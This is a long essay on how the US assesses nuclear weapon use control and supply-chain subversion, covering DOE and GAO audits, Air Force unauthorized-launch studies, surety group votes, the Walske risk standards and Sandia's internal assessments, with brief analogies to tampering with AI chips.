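According to its own history of the affair, the NSA learned in August 1983 of a bug in another country's embassy. The following year, as Eames (2020) recounts in *On the Risk of Development-Time Subversion*, the United States quietly replaced ten tons of electronic equipment in its Moscow embassy, and analysts discovered a sophisticated bug in a small number of IBM Selectric typewriters. The earliest bug dated from 1976, and routine inspections had missed the bugs for eight years. Once NSA staff knew what to look for on an X-ray, they found more in the embassy and in the consulate in Leningrad.

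So d had been close to zero for years and then rose sharply, although the typewriters had not changed. The clean inspections had been almost worthless as evidence, and the inspectors had no way of knowing this until a friendly government provided a tip.

Eames, who works at Sandia, argues that no developer of a real system can shut an adversary out completely. The government blocks many routes of attack by certifying trusted chip factories, isolating computer networks and vetting design teams. But supply chains are global, designers may not know about distant suppliers, and nobody can know who will interfere, or where. Sandia researchers have built a model called PRESTIGE that maps a development process and the possible attacks on it, then uses game theory to estimate where the risk is greatest. The model can help a manager decide where to spend money, but it can't supply the number that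 Sandia lacked in the 1960s, because somebody still has to guess what the adversary can do.

The Department of Energy (DOE) addresses this problem through a programme called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Supplier Quality Management at National Nuclear Security Administration Sites* (2018) traces the programme to November 2015, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote stricter requirements into its quality policy because more weapon components were coming through foreign supply chains and adversaries were growing more sophisticated.

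The Department of Energy's order on use control from August of that year, since replaced, required the programme to protect its supply chain and guard against any part in which somebody had hidden a means to "override or degrade" use control or the weapon's other functions. It also required documents giving "evidentiary trust" that nobody had subverted or corrupted the weapons or their parts. The order states that words such as "prevent" and "ensure" imply an absolute assurance, "which cannot be guaranteed", and that the aim is to make subversion as unlikely as reasonably practicable.

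It is hard to say what evidence would earn that trust. A certificate records who made a part. A functional test shows that the part does what it should, but a part could pass and still do something else when it receives a signal that no tester has sent. Dismantling a part can reveal more, but it destroys the part, and the result applies to the rest of the batch only if an adversary could not have altered just a few parts. The same limit applies to sampling AI chips. The order listed ways to "efficiently detect subversion" among the subjects for research, so its drafters evidently did not think they had them.

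The order also made one official, the assistant deputy administrator for stockpile management, responsible for overseeing the programme, chairing its steering group, deciding when members could not agree, and accepting whatever risk remained. An outsider would prefer that one person lead the search for risks and another accept those that remain, though the arrangement may work well.

### What the auditors found

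The 2018 audit found no sign that the weapons sites were managing their suppliers ineffectively. But the supplier evaluations it examined mainly assessed whether a company had a sound quality management system, and a company with excellent procedures can still pass on a part that somebody else has altered. At Los Alamos, only 15 percent of personnel in the weapons design and production organizations had taken a two-hour course on spotting counterfeit parts. Those personnel included managers and administrative staff who did not need the course, but the laboratory had no list of the people who did.

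The same audit treated repeated evaluations as waste. It found seven cases in which one site had evaluated a supplier that another site had already evaluated, and it recommended sharing the results. Sharing is sensible for checks on paperwork. But if evaluators had been looking for tampering, a second evaluation by people with different habits would have been worth paying for, because independent repetition lowers the formula's result.

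Ordinary defects got through as well. In a March 2021 report, the DOE Office of Inspector General partly confirmed allegations about parts from the Kansas City plant, which makes weapon components. Two parts had passed the plant's quality programme but failed a continuity test, a basic check that current flows where it should. Staff had accepted them on certificates of conformance instead of comparing the test data with the requirements. The inspectors opened another audit to check whether other sites had the same problem. They did not suggest sabotage, but a process that lets through a part with a broken connection would be unlikely to stop one altered by a capable intelligence service.

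GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that NNSA had carried out, or begun, most of the basic practices for managing cyber risk in nuclear weapons, but had no strategy for threats specific to the weapons. Three of the seven contractors that run its sites did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. According to HSToday's summary of the report, NNSA asked Congress for $48.9 million for fiscal year 2023 for a new effort to prevent, detect and limit subversion of the stockpile and the equipment that produces it.

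GAO's auditors returned in 2023 and found the work at an early stage. NNSA had detailed information on every component of its weapons, but it had no inventory of their information technology because it had not officially defined which components counted. After a series of exercises that took a fictional weapon through its life cycle, the agency had concluded that it lacked realistic models of the cyber threat. Sandia's lock designers had lacked something similar in 1963. NNSA was preparing a model and planned to have an independent expert assess it.

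The factories were a larger problem. NNSA estimated that its Kansas City site had about 46,000 digital systems for designing and making weapon components, and that all its sites together might have hundreds of thousands. Most sites had picked one system or component to assess, partly as a learning exercise, and an assessment could take up to a year. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had assessed every system in its most critical capability and identified ways to reduce the risks.

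GAO now lists all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. NNSA finished a strategy for weapons technology in September 2023 and issued a revised cybersecurity directive a year later. One recommendation was that the directive should require third parties to validate the cybersecurity of contractors and subcontractors. GAO's note closing that recommendation describes requirements that contractors must pass on to their suppliers and a monitoring programme that NNSA's own officials approve, but it doesn't mention third parties. An auditor can confirm that an agency has written a strategy, but nobody has reported a way to confirm that the chips in a warhead haven't been tampered with.

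The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) examined the risk of malicious, counterfeit or vulnerable equipment across the department. The auditors worked from September 2022 to March 2025, published in January 2026 and made two suggestions for improving the department's process. The audit covered information technology in general, so it bears only indirectly on weapon parts. Audits closer to the weapons can be secret, as with the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Supply Chain Risk Management for the Navy's Nuclear Weapons* (2020), which is marked "SECRET".

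Some of the bluntest criticism comes from a Sandia report, *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025). It said that confidence in the software behind national security missions was "largely based on unsubstantiated assumption", and that the tools to analyze it routinely did not exist. The report covers old and purchased software across the government, not warheads in particular, and argues for a large increase in funding for work that Sandia does. But it grew out of a 2023 workshop convened by five officials, including Edward Jakes, the director of NNSA's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance Division. Most of the specialists there thought the ability to analyze software could improve at least tenfold, and perhaps a hundredfold.

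## Military studies of unauthorized launch

Sandia's blackhats tried to defeat the locks and left the codes and crews to the armed services. In an unauthorized launch study, military analysts examine the whole system: the weapon, the missile or aircraft that carries it, the support equipment and the people. They work out how someone, possibly an insider with authorized access, could launch or release the weapon before a valid order arrives.

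The results of these studies are secret, but the rules for conducting them are public. The Air Force's rules are in Instruction 91-106, *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), which the service certified as current in April 2023. The Pentagon has since replaced its higher-level policy with *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), but each service's older rules stay in force until it publishes new ones.

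### Studies for weapons without locks

Since 1960 the safety standards for American nuclear weapon systems have required "positive measures" to prevent deliberate arming, launching, firing or releasing. Positive measures are the design features, safeguards and procedures that keep a weapon under control. Specialists used "deliberate, unauthorized launch" studies to check whether missiles met this requirement. A defense agency or a contractor did the analysis, and a safety study group drawn from several military and civilian organizations judged whether the measures were adequate.

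Stevens recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s people tended to leave the problem of unauthorized launch to the military if a weapon had a PAL, because the warhead would not detonate even if the missile was launched. The special analyses dealt with weapons that had no PAL, mostly bombers and ballistic missiles. This was a sensible way to ration effort, but it relied heavily on the PAL, whose strength nobody could measure. A missile crossing a border would also have alarmed the country on the other side, even if its warhead could not detonate.

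The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993), an earlier edition of Instruction 91-106, covered only ground-launched missiles. The 2019 edition also covers aircraft, including the B-52, the F-35 and the Tornado, which European allies fly.

### From launch path to ranked scenarios

The analysts begin with a model called the launch activation path, which traces the flow of energy and information from authorization to launch or release. This shows which components an attacker would be likely to target. A single study may need many of these models.

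The analysts also draw up a life cycle flow for each piece of equipment on the path, to help identify where and when somebody could gain access to it. The analysis therefore covers tampering before delivery, which the older rules handled unevenly. In 1993 the Air Force told its analysts to look at contractors' plants, depots and transport, but also to assume that delivered equipment had no manufacturing defects that could contribute to a launch.

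The analysts then examine components one at a time, in what the Air Force calls launch action studies, and disregard any protection from outside the component. They divide the possible interference into "basic events", each a single attack on a single component. They rate each event for technical feasibility (whether anyone could develop the attack and make it work) and completion without intervention (whether the attacker could finish before somebody noticed and stopped him). A scenario combines basic events into a complete route to an unauthorized launch.

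The Air Force now keeps its rating guidelines in a separate procedures guide, but in 1993 it published the scale, which was high, medium, low or unlikely. In each of two categories, a scenario started with the rating of its lowest-rated step, and its overall rating was the lower of the two results. A steering committee could then adjust the rating for considerations that were hard to quantify.

There is a sound rule of probability behind this. A chain of steps cannot be more likely to succeed than its hardest step:

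P(every step succeeds) ≤ the smallest P(one step succeeds)

The rating is therefore an upper limit on a scenario's chance of success, which makes it cautious but less useful for comparing scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that "high" means a 90 percent chance of success, "medium" 50 percent and "low" 10 percent, and that the steps are independent. A scenario with five high steps and one low step gets a low rating and has about a 6 percent chance of success. A scenario with six medium steps gets a medium rating but has less than a 2 percent chance. The drafters evidently saw the problem, because they told the committee to consider the number and independence of the steps when ranking scenarios. They also acknowledged that the ranking within each rating was subjective.

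A rating also does not measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. The 1993 rules required analysts to assume that an attacker could get any existing technology needed for an attack and knew how to use it. That assumption is good for finding weaknesses, but it means that nobody can read the ranking as the chance of an unauthorized launch. Calculating that chance would require knowing who might make the attempt, which Sandia's engineers could not estimate either.

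Under the 2019 rules, a scenario counts as credible only if the federal agency responsible for that type of vulnerability judges it so. For code components, that agency is the NSA. The rule brings in expertise from outside the Air Force and should prevent spending on fanciful scenarios. It could also exclude a real threat, because an agency that cannot make an attack work may not believe that somebody else can. The NSA, for example, could not make an attack work against Sandia's first coded switch.

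### Deciding what to fix

The list of scenarios goes into a threat mitigation program, in which analysts compare possible remedies, such as redesigning equipment or changing a procedure. They adjust the two ratings as though a remedy were in place, rank the scenarios again, and estimate the money and staff the remedy would require. The ratings are probably most useful for this comparison. Even if nobody knows the true chance of a launch, analysts can often tell that one change would obstruct more scenarios than another.

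The Air Force concedes that "total mitigation of a threat remains rarely feasible or economically reasonable". The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), in its 2021 revision, also states that nobody can completely eliminate the chance of an unauthorized launch, and it sets the goal of making that chance as small as possible. The 2024 policy defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event. An official who tells the public that these measures prevent unauthorized use may therefore mean something weaker than the public assumes.

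The 2019 instruction gives no threshold for deciding how much remaining risk to accept. Under it, the manager of the affected weapon programme recommends remedies when the calculated risk is "high enough for concern". Those who manage the risk may choose among the remedies by their own criteria, including cost and the effect on operations. The programme manager is also responsible for procuring or modifying the weapon system, and has to fund the remedies separately.

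The same manager co-chairs the steering committee that approves credible scenarios and decides when a study is outdated. The other chair comes from the Air Force Safety Center, and the members include the NSA, the Navy and DOE, so the manager cannot easily hide a problem alone. But the manager must also deliver the weapon on time and within budget, and still has a say in which scenarios count as credible. That may be unavoidable, since a committee with no responsibility for cost could keep demanding fixes indefinitely.

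### Who may do the study, and who may read it

The Air Force may hire a contractor for the study, but the system's prime contractor, subcontractors and suppliers may not take part, even as consultants. In 1993 the ban covered only the company developing the system or the modification. In the early 1980s the Army let Martin Marietta, the contractor for the Pershing II missile, conduct the launch studies of its own system. According to Stevens, the company did so largely at the urging of an Army captain, John Hogan.

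The current ban still leaves the designers some influence. A company developing a weapon system may complete launch action studies of its components, and the team doing the larger study is supposed to start from these. This is reasonable because the developers know the components best, and Stevens thought that sort of immersion mattered more than independence. But if the developers have overlooked a weakness, the independent team has to find it without help from their studies.

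Companies bidding for the work are not allowed to see earlier studies, which keeps the most dangerous information away from firms that will never need it. The winning company may request them. Reading the old studies should save the new team months, but it may also lead the team to overlook the same things its predecessors did. If it does, two studies that find nothing new provide less assurance than two independent searches would.

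The strictest controls apply to people who read the studies. Anyone who sees them, whether military, civilian or contractor, is permanently barred from the two-person teams that control, operate or maintain an assembled nuclear weapon system. They also may not handle or keep custody of the documents used to control the weapons. They may still supervise people who do these jobs, as long as they do not act as team members themselves.

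People must accept these limits in writing before they get access, and they can refuse without harm to their careers. The Safety Center keeps a master list of everyone who has had access, the personnel office puts a code in the records of military readers, and the two offices check their records against each other twice a year. In 1993 the restriction applied only to the system or component that the study covered, and a reader could request a waiver if the system underwent a major modification. The letter that readers now sign covers nuclear weapon systems in general. The Pentagon applies a similar bar to people with access to Sigma 14 secrets about a weapon's vulnerabilities.

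The Air Force wants to keep anyone who knows a weapon's weaknesses from being one of the two people alone with it. This separation leaves fewer people to review the studies. An experienced missile officer might spot a mistake in a study, but he would have to give up part of his future work to read it. Commands have orders to keep the number of readers small, partly so that these limits don't affect too many people. Operational commands put members on the study teams, so the studies draw on operational experience, but few of the people who handle the weapons every day can check the results. A wing commander, who runs a base's nuclear forces, may receive only a summary.

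People outside the government learn even less. The 1993 classification guide treated the existence of these studies as unclassified, but a collection of scenarios covering several areas of a weapon's vulnerability as Top Secret. An official could confirm that the Air Force had studied a missile but say almost nothing about what the study found.

### The group that votes

A finished study goes to the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which judges whether the whole system meets the Pentagon's standards and proposes safety rules for operating it. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) describes the group's procedures. The Air Force convenes the group for each study, and the group disbands when its report is complete. Each weapon system must have an operational review at least every five years.

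The group has six permanent votes. Four belong to parts of the Air Force, one to DOE and one to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that represents the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the group. The chair, also from the Air Force, votes only to break a tie. Other organizations, including the NSA, the Navy and NATO's military headquarters in Europe, can vote when the group discusses matters in their area. NATO could therefore have a say in an American assessment, though the Air Force does not specify how much NATO's representative would see.

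Voting members must not be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the weapon system. They must represent the "interests and position" of the organization that sent them but also form their judgments independently, which may be difficult for an officer whose command wants a missile in service by a certain date. The Air Force sets a stricter rule for the people who write the group's technical safety analysis, who must be managerially, financially and technically independent of those who build or operate the system.

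Members may also vote without having seen the same evidence. Under the Pentagon's manual, the chair may see the information DOE supplies about specific security vulnerabilities, but other members may see it only if they need to know. The group keeps specific findings from these restricted discussions out of its open findings. These restrictions protect the secret, but a member may vote on a system without knowing about its most serious weakness.

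The group can find that a system meets the standards, that it does not, or that nobody can verify whether it does. If a system fails, the group may recommend stopping operations, or it may draft rules that let them continue "with an identified vulnerability" while keeping the system as safe as operational requirements allow. A weapon can therefore have approved safety rules even if the Pentagon knows of a way around its protections.

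A finding or recommendation needs a majority. Members who disagree can attach a formal dissent, called a minority opinion, to the group's report. They must tell the chair before the study ends and submit the text within five working days, and every member who supports it signs it. The opinion has the same format as the majority's findings, and the report's summary must mention it. Once the members have signed the report, nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors, so a senior official can reject a dissent but cannot delete it from the report.

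He can also reject the majority's view, because the group only advises. The Air Force describes the group's vote as "a tabulation" of opinion, and the Pentagon's manual gives the group no oversight responsibility. The Air Force writes its own report and encloses the group's report with it. In its own report, the Air Force approves or disapproves each recommendation, with reasons, and must explain any disagreement with the group about whether the system meets the standards.

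The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment makes the final decision on safety rules. Objections to the draft rules from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency must be "resolved" before officials ask for his approval, but objections from DOE's nuclear agency need only be "considered". The civilian department that designs the warheads, which is the most independent of the military, therefore has a weaker right to delay a decision.

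### The Pershing II countdown

Very little about these votes is public, but Stevens describes one that he lost. In the early 1980s the Army was preparing to deploy the Pershing II, a nuclear missile meant for West Germany. Army analysts had studied simulated launches of the older Pershing Ia and concluded that human error during the countdown had caused many of the failures. The Army therefore wanted crews to practise on missiles on alert, with live nuclear warheads and working rocket motors. A crew would go through the countdown with simulated codes, keeping the PAL locked throughout, and stop one second before launch.

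Stevens was to be technical adviser to the missile's safety study, scheduled for March 1983. He had heard of the exercise earlier and thought it so absurd that some review would surely reject it, but none did. When the Army presented the exercise for approval, he drafted a statement recommending that the group delete it because the positive measures against a nuclear detonation and an unauthorized launch would be inadequate. The voting members rejected his statement 5–2. Only DOE and the Field Command of the Defense Nuclear Agency, another Pentagon body, supported it, and it became an official minority opinion.

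Stevens calls the launch danger "deliberate", though an exercise that went wrong would look more like an accident. He cites the third of the Pentagon's standards, which in the current list covers inadvertent launches. His more important point is that the Army proposed to repeatedly bring a live missile as close as possible to launch for training.

The Army had a case for the exercise, because a crew that makes mistakes in a countdown may fail to launch when the President orders it, which also violates the "always/never" rule. With the PAL locked, a mistake should not have led to a nuclear explosion. Anyone who held the older view that unauthorized launch was a minor problem for weapons with PALs could reasonably have accepted the exercise. Stevens's objection seems stronger, though, because the Army wanted to remove several protections at once and rely heavily on the ones that remained. His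 account does not explain why the Army could not have practiced nearly as well on a missile without a warhead.

The vote shows who disagreed, and that is useful. The two supporters came from a civilian department and a defense agency, and the five opponents presumably included the commands that wanted or would use the missile. How much weight their majority deserves depends on whether they judged separately. Suppose that each member is right 70 percent of the time and that, before the vote, the exercise was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. If all seven judged independently, the odds that the majority was right are

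(0.7/0.3)^(5 − 2) ≈ 12.7 to 1

or about 93 percent. If the five were all following a single military position, they count as one judgment against two. The exponent becomes 1 − 2, and the chance that the majority was right falls to 30 percent. The tally is 5–2 either way. Under the current Air Force rules a member who cannot attend may even hand his vote to another member, so the number of votes can exceed the number of people who weighed the evidence, although the report has to mention such proxies.

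An adviser's objection also needs the support of a voting member. Stevens had no vote, though he probably knew as much about the safety of the system as any member who did. In its later manual, the Department of Defense (1996) barred advisers from submitting findings or minority opinions. They may now submit findings through the voting member from their own organization. If DOE's member had been less sympathetic in 1983, or more anxious to avoid a dispute with the Army, the objection might have left no official trace. A report can therefore be unanimous even when advisers had doubts, because no voting member was willing to sign their objection.

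The dispute also raised the question of what it meant for two departments to be responsible for the safety of the same weapons. A 1983 agreement between the Pentagon and DOE described this responsibility as shared. Stevens wanted it to be joint, so that both departments had to be satisfied with the entire risk. That is hard to reconcile with the Pershing II vote, in which the military members could outvote DOE. Stevens was dismayed to find that Sandia's president, George Dacey, saw no real difference between "shared" and "joint." The distinction later became central to the argument over the SRAM-A missile.

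Recording a dissent does little good if nobody reads it in time. Since the mid-1970s the Army had often taken several years to publish its safety study reports and say what it would do about them, so in 1983 a missile could have entered service while a dissent about it was still unpublished. A Pentagon directive of February 1984 ended this by requiring the services to send the reports on, with their intended actions, within four months. The group's report must now reach the service within two weeks, and the member organizations must have copies within 30 days.

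Stevens's account of the episode ends with the minority opinion and does not record whether crews ever carried out the countdown. The United States later destroyed its Pershing II missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Stevens also mentions a controversy from the same period over the ground-launched cruise missile, which he described in a separate paper. The details are still classified, and the public version does not include what the dispute was about or who won.

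## Standards, independent assessment and certification

Civilian engineers had already assessed a weapon several times before a military study group judged it. Their standard for what was "good enough" was numerical for accidents, but for unauthorized use it was a sentence with no number.

### The Walske letter

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon's requirements for a new warhead typically said that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure must not exceed one in a million. They did not say one in a million of what. As Stevens explains, the figure could have applied to each weapon, each type of weapon system, or the entire stockpile for a year. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, worried about what critics might make of this. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of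 them, then

10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻²

or one chance in 100 of an accidental nuclear detonation somewhere. No official could have accepted that.

Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and asked how much lower the chance should be in everyday conditions. The answer was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, so the national figure became

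10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk". Walske's letter of March 14, 1968 made both limits standard for future weapons. They were still essentially the rule in 2014, according to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by a Sandia engineer.

How much risk to accept was a political choice. Weaver describes an earlier military study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended limiting the chance of an accidental atomic bomb explosion to one in 125 a year.

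Walske's total also covers only normal conditions. Thirty weapons in accidents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation, would add a risk of about 3 in 100,000, three times his figure for the entire stockpile. The standard does not limit the number of accidents, so an air force that kept armed bombers flying around the clock could meet it as easily as one that kept its bombs in bunkers.

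Nobody could confirm these numbers by testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. There were also far too few real accidents to help. Yet Walske wrote, after informal talks with laboratory staff, that the new standards would not make weapons slower or costlier to develop. He and the laboratories evidently expected existing design methods to meet them.

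Tests undermined that confidence. Sandia formed a nuclear safety department the same year, and its engineers began exposing components to fire and other abuse. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and switches closed when struck. The engineers displayed the results to managers and visiting officials in a "burned board room." They then stopped relying only on calculated probabilities and adopted design principles, such as keeping stray energy away from the detonators and using an arming signal that no accident would produce. The number remained a target, but the evidence that a weapon met it was mostly an argument from physics.

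### Why the number applies only to accidents

Walske's limits cover component malfunctions that occur without any input signals other than specified ones, such as those used for monitoring. A thief trying to detonate a stolen weapon would supply input signals, so the limits do not cover him. Rewording them would not have fixed this, because the reasoning behind the number treats malfunctions as chance events.

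To estimate the risk from an accident, a safety engineer averages over the conditions it might create:

P(detonation in an accident) = the sum, over all conditions, of P(condition) × P(detonation, given that condition)

If only one combination of heat, impact and stray current would set off the weapon, and it occurs in one accident in ten million, the weapon easily meets the standard. But an attacker would look for a combination that works, so his chance of success depends on the worst condition he can find and create, however rarely it would occur in an accident.

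Adding more protective parts helps less against a thief than against accidents. If three switches each close by chance in one accident in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three close in one accident in a million. But a thief who works out how to defeat one switch can probably defeat the other two if they are of the same kind. If he has an even chance of defeating the first, his chance of getting past all three is close to one in two, instead of the one in eight it would be if his chances against each were independent.

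Walske could multiply the risk for one bomb by 10,000 to get the risk for the whole group because a random failure in one bomb does not make a failure in another more likely. But every weapon of the same design shares its flaws, so if an adversary discovers one, the risk to the whole group rises at once, although the hardware has not changed.

An arming signal that prevents accidents may not prevent deliberate misuse. A switch that closes only for an unusual pattern of pulses will resist lightning even if the pattern is printed in a manual, but a thief who has the manual could close it. Sandia's engineers knew this well, since the first PAL had begun as a safety switch. Similarly, an AI chip manufacturer might truthfully report that a limit on computation fails by accident once in a billion operations, but a buyer would still not know how long the limit would hold against someone trying to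 remove it.

### A standard without a number

The Department of Energy's standards of April 1996, which Stevens reproduces, require "positive measures" for five purposes. Two of the five are the use-control standards, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's (1997) revision of the order. These are to minimize the possibility of deliberate unauthorized acts that could set off a weapon's high explosive, and to "minimize the possibility of or delay unauthorized nuclear detonation".

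The Department of Energy's 2015 order on use control, Order 452.4C, defines delay as an effect that impedes an adversary, without giving a duration. A lock that delays a thief for ten minutes meets that definition, and so does one that delays him for a month. Classified requirements may set minimum times for particular weapons, but the public cannot know whether they do. The closest thing to a public benchmark is the order's instruction to research managers to pursue options whose ability to delay or deny was at least equivalent to that of "current nonviolent disablement systems", but the strength of those systems is secret.

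The five standards also omit half the purpose of use control. According to the 2015 order, they do not explicitly require that the weapon work when the President orders its use. An assessor who applied only these standards could approve a lock that jams and blocks authorized use.

The Department of Energy replaced its 2015 Order 452.4C with Order 452.4D on May 20, 2024, and replaced that with the current order, 452.4E, on August 5, 2026. Much of the content is the same, but some changes weakened it. The 2015 order required the department to install improved security and use-control features whenever it refurbished a weapon, unless officials documented overriding reasons not to. Since 2024, the department has only had to evaluate such improvements. The 2015 order also set a research goal of making unauthorized use of a weapon impossible without remanufacturing it. Neither later edition lists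 this among its research aims.

The 2024 edition also dropped the earlier admission that nobody can guarantee that unauthorized use will be prevented, though it kept the aim of making such use as unlikely as reasonably practicable. The requirements in the 2026 edition include neither the admission nor the aim, perhaps because the drafters thought other directives covered them. Someone who read only the current requirements might think the department had become more confident in its use-control devices, when only the wording had changed.

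### The dispute over two-part standards

In 1990 Dick Brodie, a safety specialist at Sandia, proposed rewriting the standards. Study groups, and even members of the same group, interpreted the existing ones differently. Some systems had "passed", but officials later judged them unacceptable. Brodie wanted standards that a wide audience could understand, including people outside the weapons programme.

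The old standards addressed only the prevention of an unwanted event, such as a nuclear detonation. Brodie's had two parts. Assessors would ask how well the measures prevented the actions that could cause the event, and how well they limited the harm if those actions happened anyway. In terms of probability,

P(event) = P(cause) × P(event, given the cause)

so a low value for one factor can make up for a high value for the other. Stevens recognized a method that he and two colleagues had developed in the 1970s for studying the transport of weapons, without the numbers.

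Letting strength in one area offset weakness in another makes sense for preventing accidents. A bomb with sensitive explosive that never goes near an aircraft may be safer than a better-built bomb on a runway. The trade is more dangerous for use control, because strong guards could excuse a weak lock, and the lock is meant to protect the weapon after the guards have failed. Brodie's answer was that a weapon could pass with a weakness in one part, but its owners would then need a plan to correct it.

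An outsider would be more troubled by Brodie's principle that if decision-makers found a weapon system acceptable for continued operation, an evaluation against the standards should show that it met them. He presumably wanted to end the embarrassment of study groups and senior officials reaching opposite conclusions. But if a standard is adjusted until it agrees with the decisions, people can no longer use it to check whether those decisions were right.

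A department committee set up a working group on the proposal in June 1992, and by early 1993 its members had split. The department's headquarters and Sandia wanted two-part standards. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's field offices wanted single standards, each of which a weapon had to meet independently of the others. That was stricter in one way, but they also wanted to define use control narrowly, as covering only detonation in the "intended mode", which presumably meant through the weapon's own arming and firing system. The use-control standard would then not have covered an attacker who found another way to cause a nuclear explosion.

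Ben Corley, who represented the department's Albuquerque office, and others said that the version favored by headquarters and Sandia would "shut down the (weapons) complex". Stevens does not record their reasons. They may have feared endless paperwork or believed that existing operations could not meet the proposed standards. Nobody outside the working group could have known which of these very different objections they meant.

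The committee took no action. Stevens credits the eventual settlement to pressure from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent government body that oversees the department's nuclear sites. In January 1993 the board had extended its attention to the safety of assembling and dismantling weapons. The Albuquerque office adopted a version of the two-part standards in July 1995, and headquarters followed in April 1996. One standard covers preventing accidents and another covers preventing fire or explosion "given accidents", but none covers how well a lock must hold once a thief has the weapon.

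Stevens took no part in the dispute and reconstructed it from the files of Brodie and a colleague. He found little sign that Sandia's senior managers had fought for the proposal, although one vice president endorsed it. When he wrote, the Pentagon's standards were still essentially those of 1960, so the two departments judged the same weapon against differently worded requirements.

### Assessors inside Sandia

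The designers of a protective device judged it first, and other employees of Sandia National Laboratories then checked their claims. Sandia's *Center 400 Surety Assessment, Engineering & Analysis* (2014), a presentation by the laboratory's assessment centre, summarizes the sequence as "assert", "challenge" and "conclude". The teams responsible for a weapon assert that it is sound, independent assessors and a red team of outside experts challenge them, and the laboratory states the conclusion in a letter.

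"Independent" here meant separate from the design team. In 2014 the designers and the centre's assessors all worked for Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran the laboratory for the government. In 1968 Sandia had put its new safety department under the vice president who was also responsible for developing weapons. An assessor could argue that a design was inadequate, but a manager responsible for delivering the weapon could overrule him.

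In late 1991 Al Narath, Sandia's president, brought the laboratory's specialists in reliability, safety, security and use control together in a Surety Assessment Center. A group for assessing use control appears to have followed in 1992, according to a timeline in the presentation. Stevens was unimpressed. The centre's first director, Dick Schwoebel, was a materials scientist with no experience of weapon development, and about 16 departments reported to him. Jim Ney, who had succeeded Stevens as head of nuclear safety, had to accept a demotion to stay in the field.

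Stevens is not neutral about the end of his own department. Schwoebel had led Sandia's respected investigation of the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa*, and he argued for Brodie's standards when few other managers did. A director without old loyalties to particular designs may also find it easier to criticize them. Stevens's worry is still partly justified, because a director who does not know the technology has to depend on the people he is supposed to check.

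Another argument in 1994 was about the purpose of assessments. A group of mostly Energy Department and Sandia staff drafted a report favoring probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear power industry in which analysts identify the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the chance of each. Stevens called the draft a "blatant end-run" around Sandia's way of working. He feared that assessments would be designed mainly to be defensible before reviewers, and that this would partly replace the judgment of engineers who knew the technology deeply.

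A defensible assessment is useful to reviewers outside the laboratory because they can question the numbers in a written calculation, whereas they can only accept or reject an expert's feel for a circuit. But false precision can hide ignorance, and Sandia's burned circuit boards had shown how much the earlier calculations had missed. The method would have helped least with use control, where the crucial number is the chance that a clever person defeats the device.

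By 2014 the safety department had eight engineers, a technician, an administrative specialist and a manager, a small group for a whole stockpile. Certified assessors had to show each year that they were competent in their discipline, which for safety covered 21 subjects, including use-control systems. Members of the department also served on the safety study groups of the Energy Department and the military. If an engineer misses a fault as an assessor at Sandia and then sits on the group that reviews the weapon, the second review is more a repeat of the first than an independent check.

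The presentation gives no such details for the use-control group and none of the centre's findings. It includes a promise that Sandia's products "can be trusted without doubt", a stronger assurance than the department's order gave the following year.

### The Energy Department's evaluations

The department's orders require periodic evaluations of the measures against three kinds of malicious act. A deliberate unauthorized act is any harmful interference with a weapon or its parts. Deliberate unauthorized use includes an unauthorized nuclear detonation and, in the 2015 definition, the theft of a weapon even if it never detonates. The third kind is denial of authorized use, whose possible effects under the 2015 order included a mere "perception" that important parts were not working properly. A false but convincing story about a jammed lock could therefore do some of the harm the rules are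 meant to prevent, which may make officials reluctant to discuss even mistaken criticism.

The evaluators examine the procedures, tools, test equipment and buildings at plants that handle complete nuclear explosives, and component designs and production at sites that make only parts. At both, they compare the protective measures with "credible" present and future threats.

Contractors do much of this work. Under the 2015 order, each had to arrange evaluations of its own designs and production. The federal managers of the department's field offices then check the contractors' work. The current order requires these managers to conduct audits based on "competent, independent reviews" and to record the conclusions and how the findings were resolved. In 2015 and 2024, a field office that lacked qualified experts could ask headquarters for help. The current list of field managers' duties omits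 this. If the offices can no longer get this help, the loss is serious, because an auditor who does not understand a lock can confirm only that somebody reviewed it.

One assistant deputy administrator at headquarters oversees supply-chain assurance, accepts the remaining risk, and manages these evaluations. That official directs the assessment of how well use-control features work, including those on weapons in military custody.

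The two departments also have a joint agreement from January 1981 on assessing the effectiveness of use control, which is cited in an order by the U.S. Department of Energy (2010). The public can read the orders that require all these evaluations, but the findings about how to defeat a lock are kept secret as Sigma 14 information.

### The laboratory directors and their red teams

Under Section 2525 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2018 edition), the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command must each year assess every type of nuclear weapon for which they are responsible. Each laboratory head must use at least one red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The red team reviews and challenges the assessment and reports its findings to that laboratory's head.

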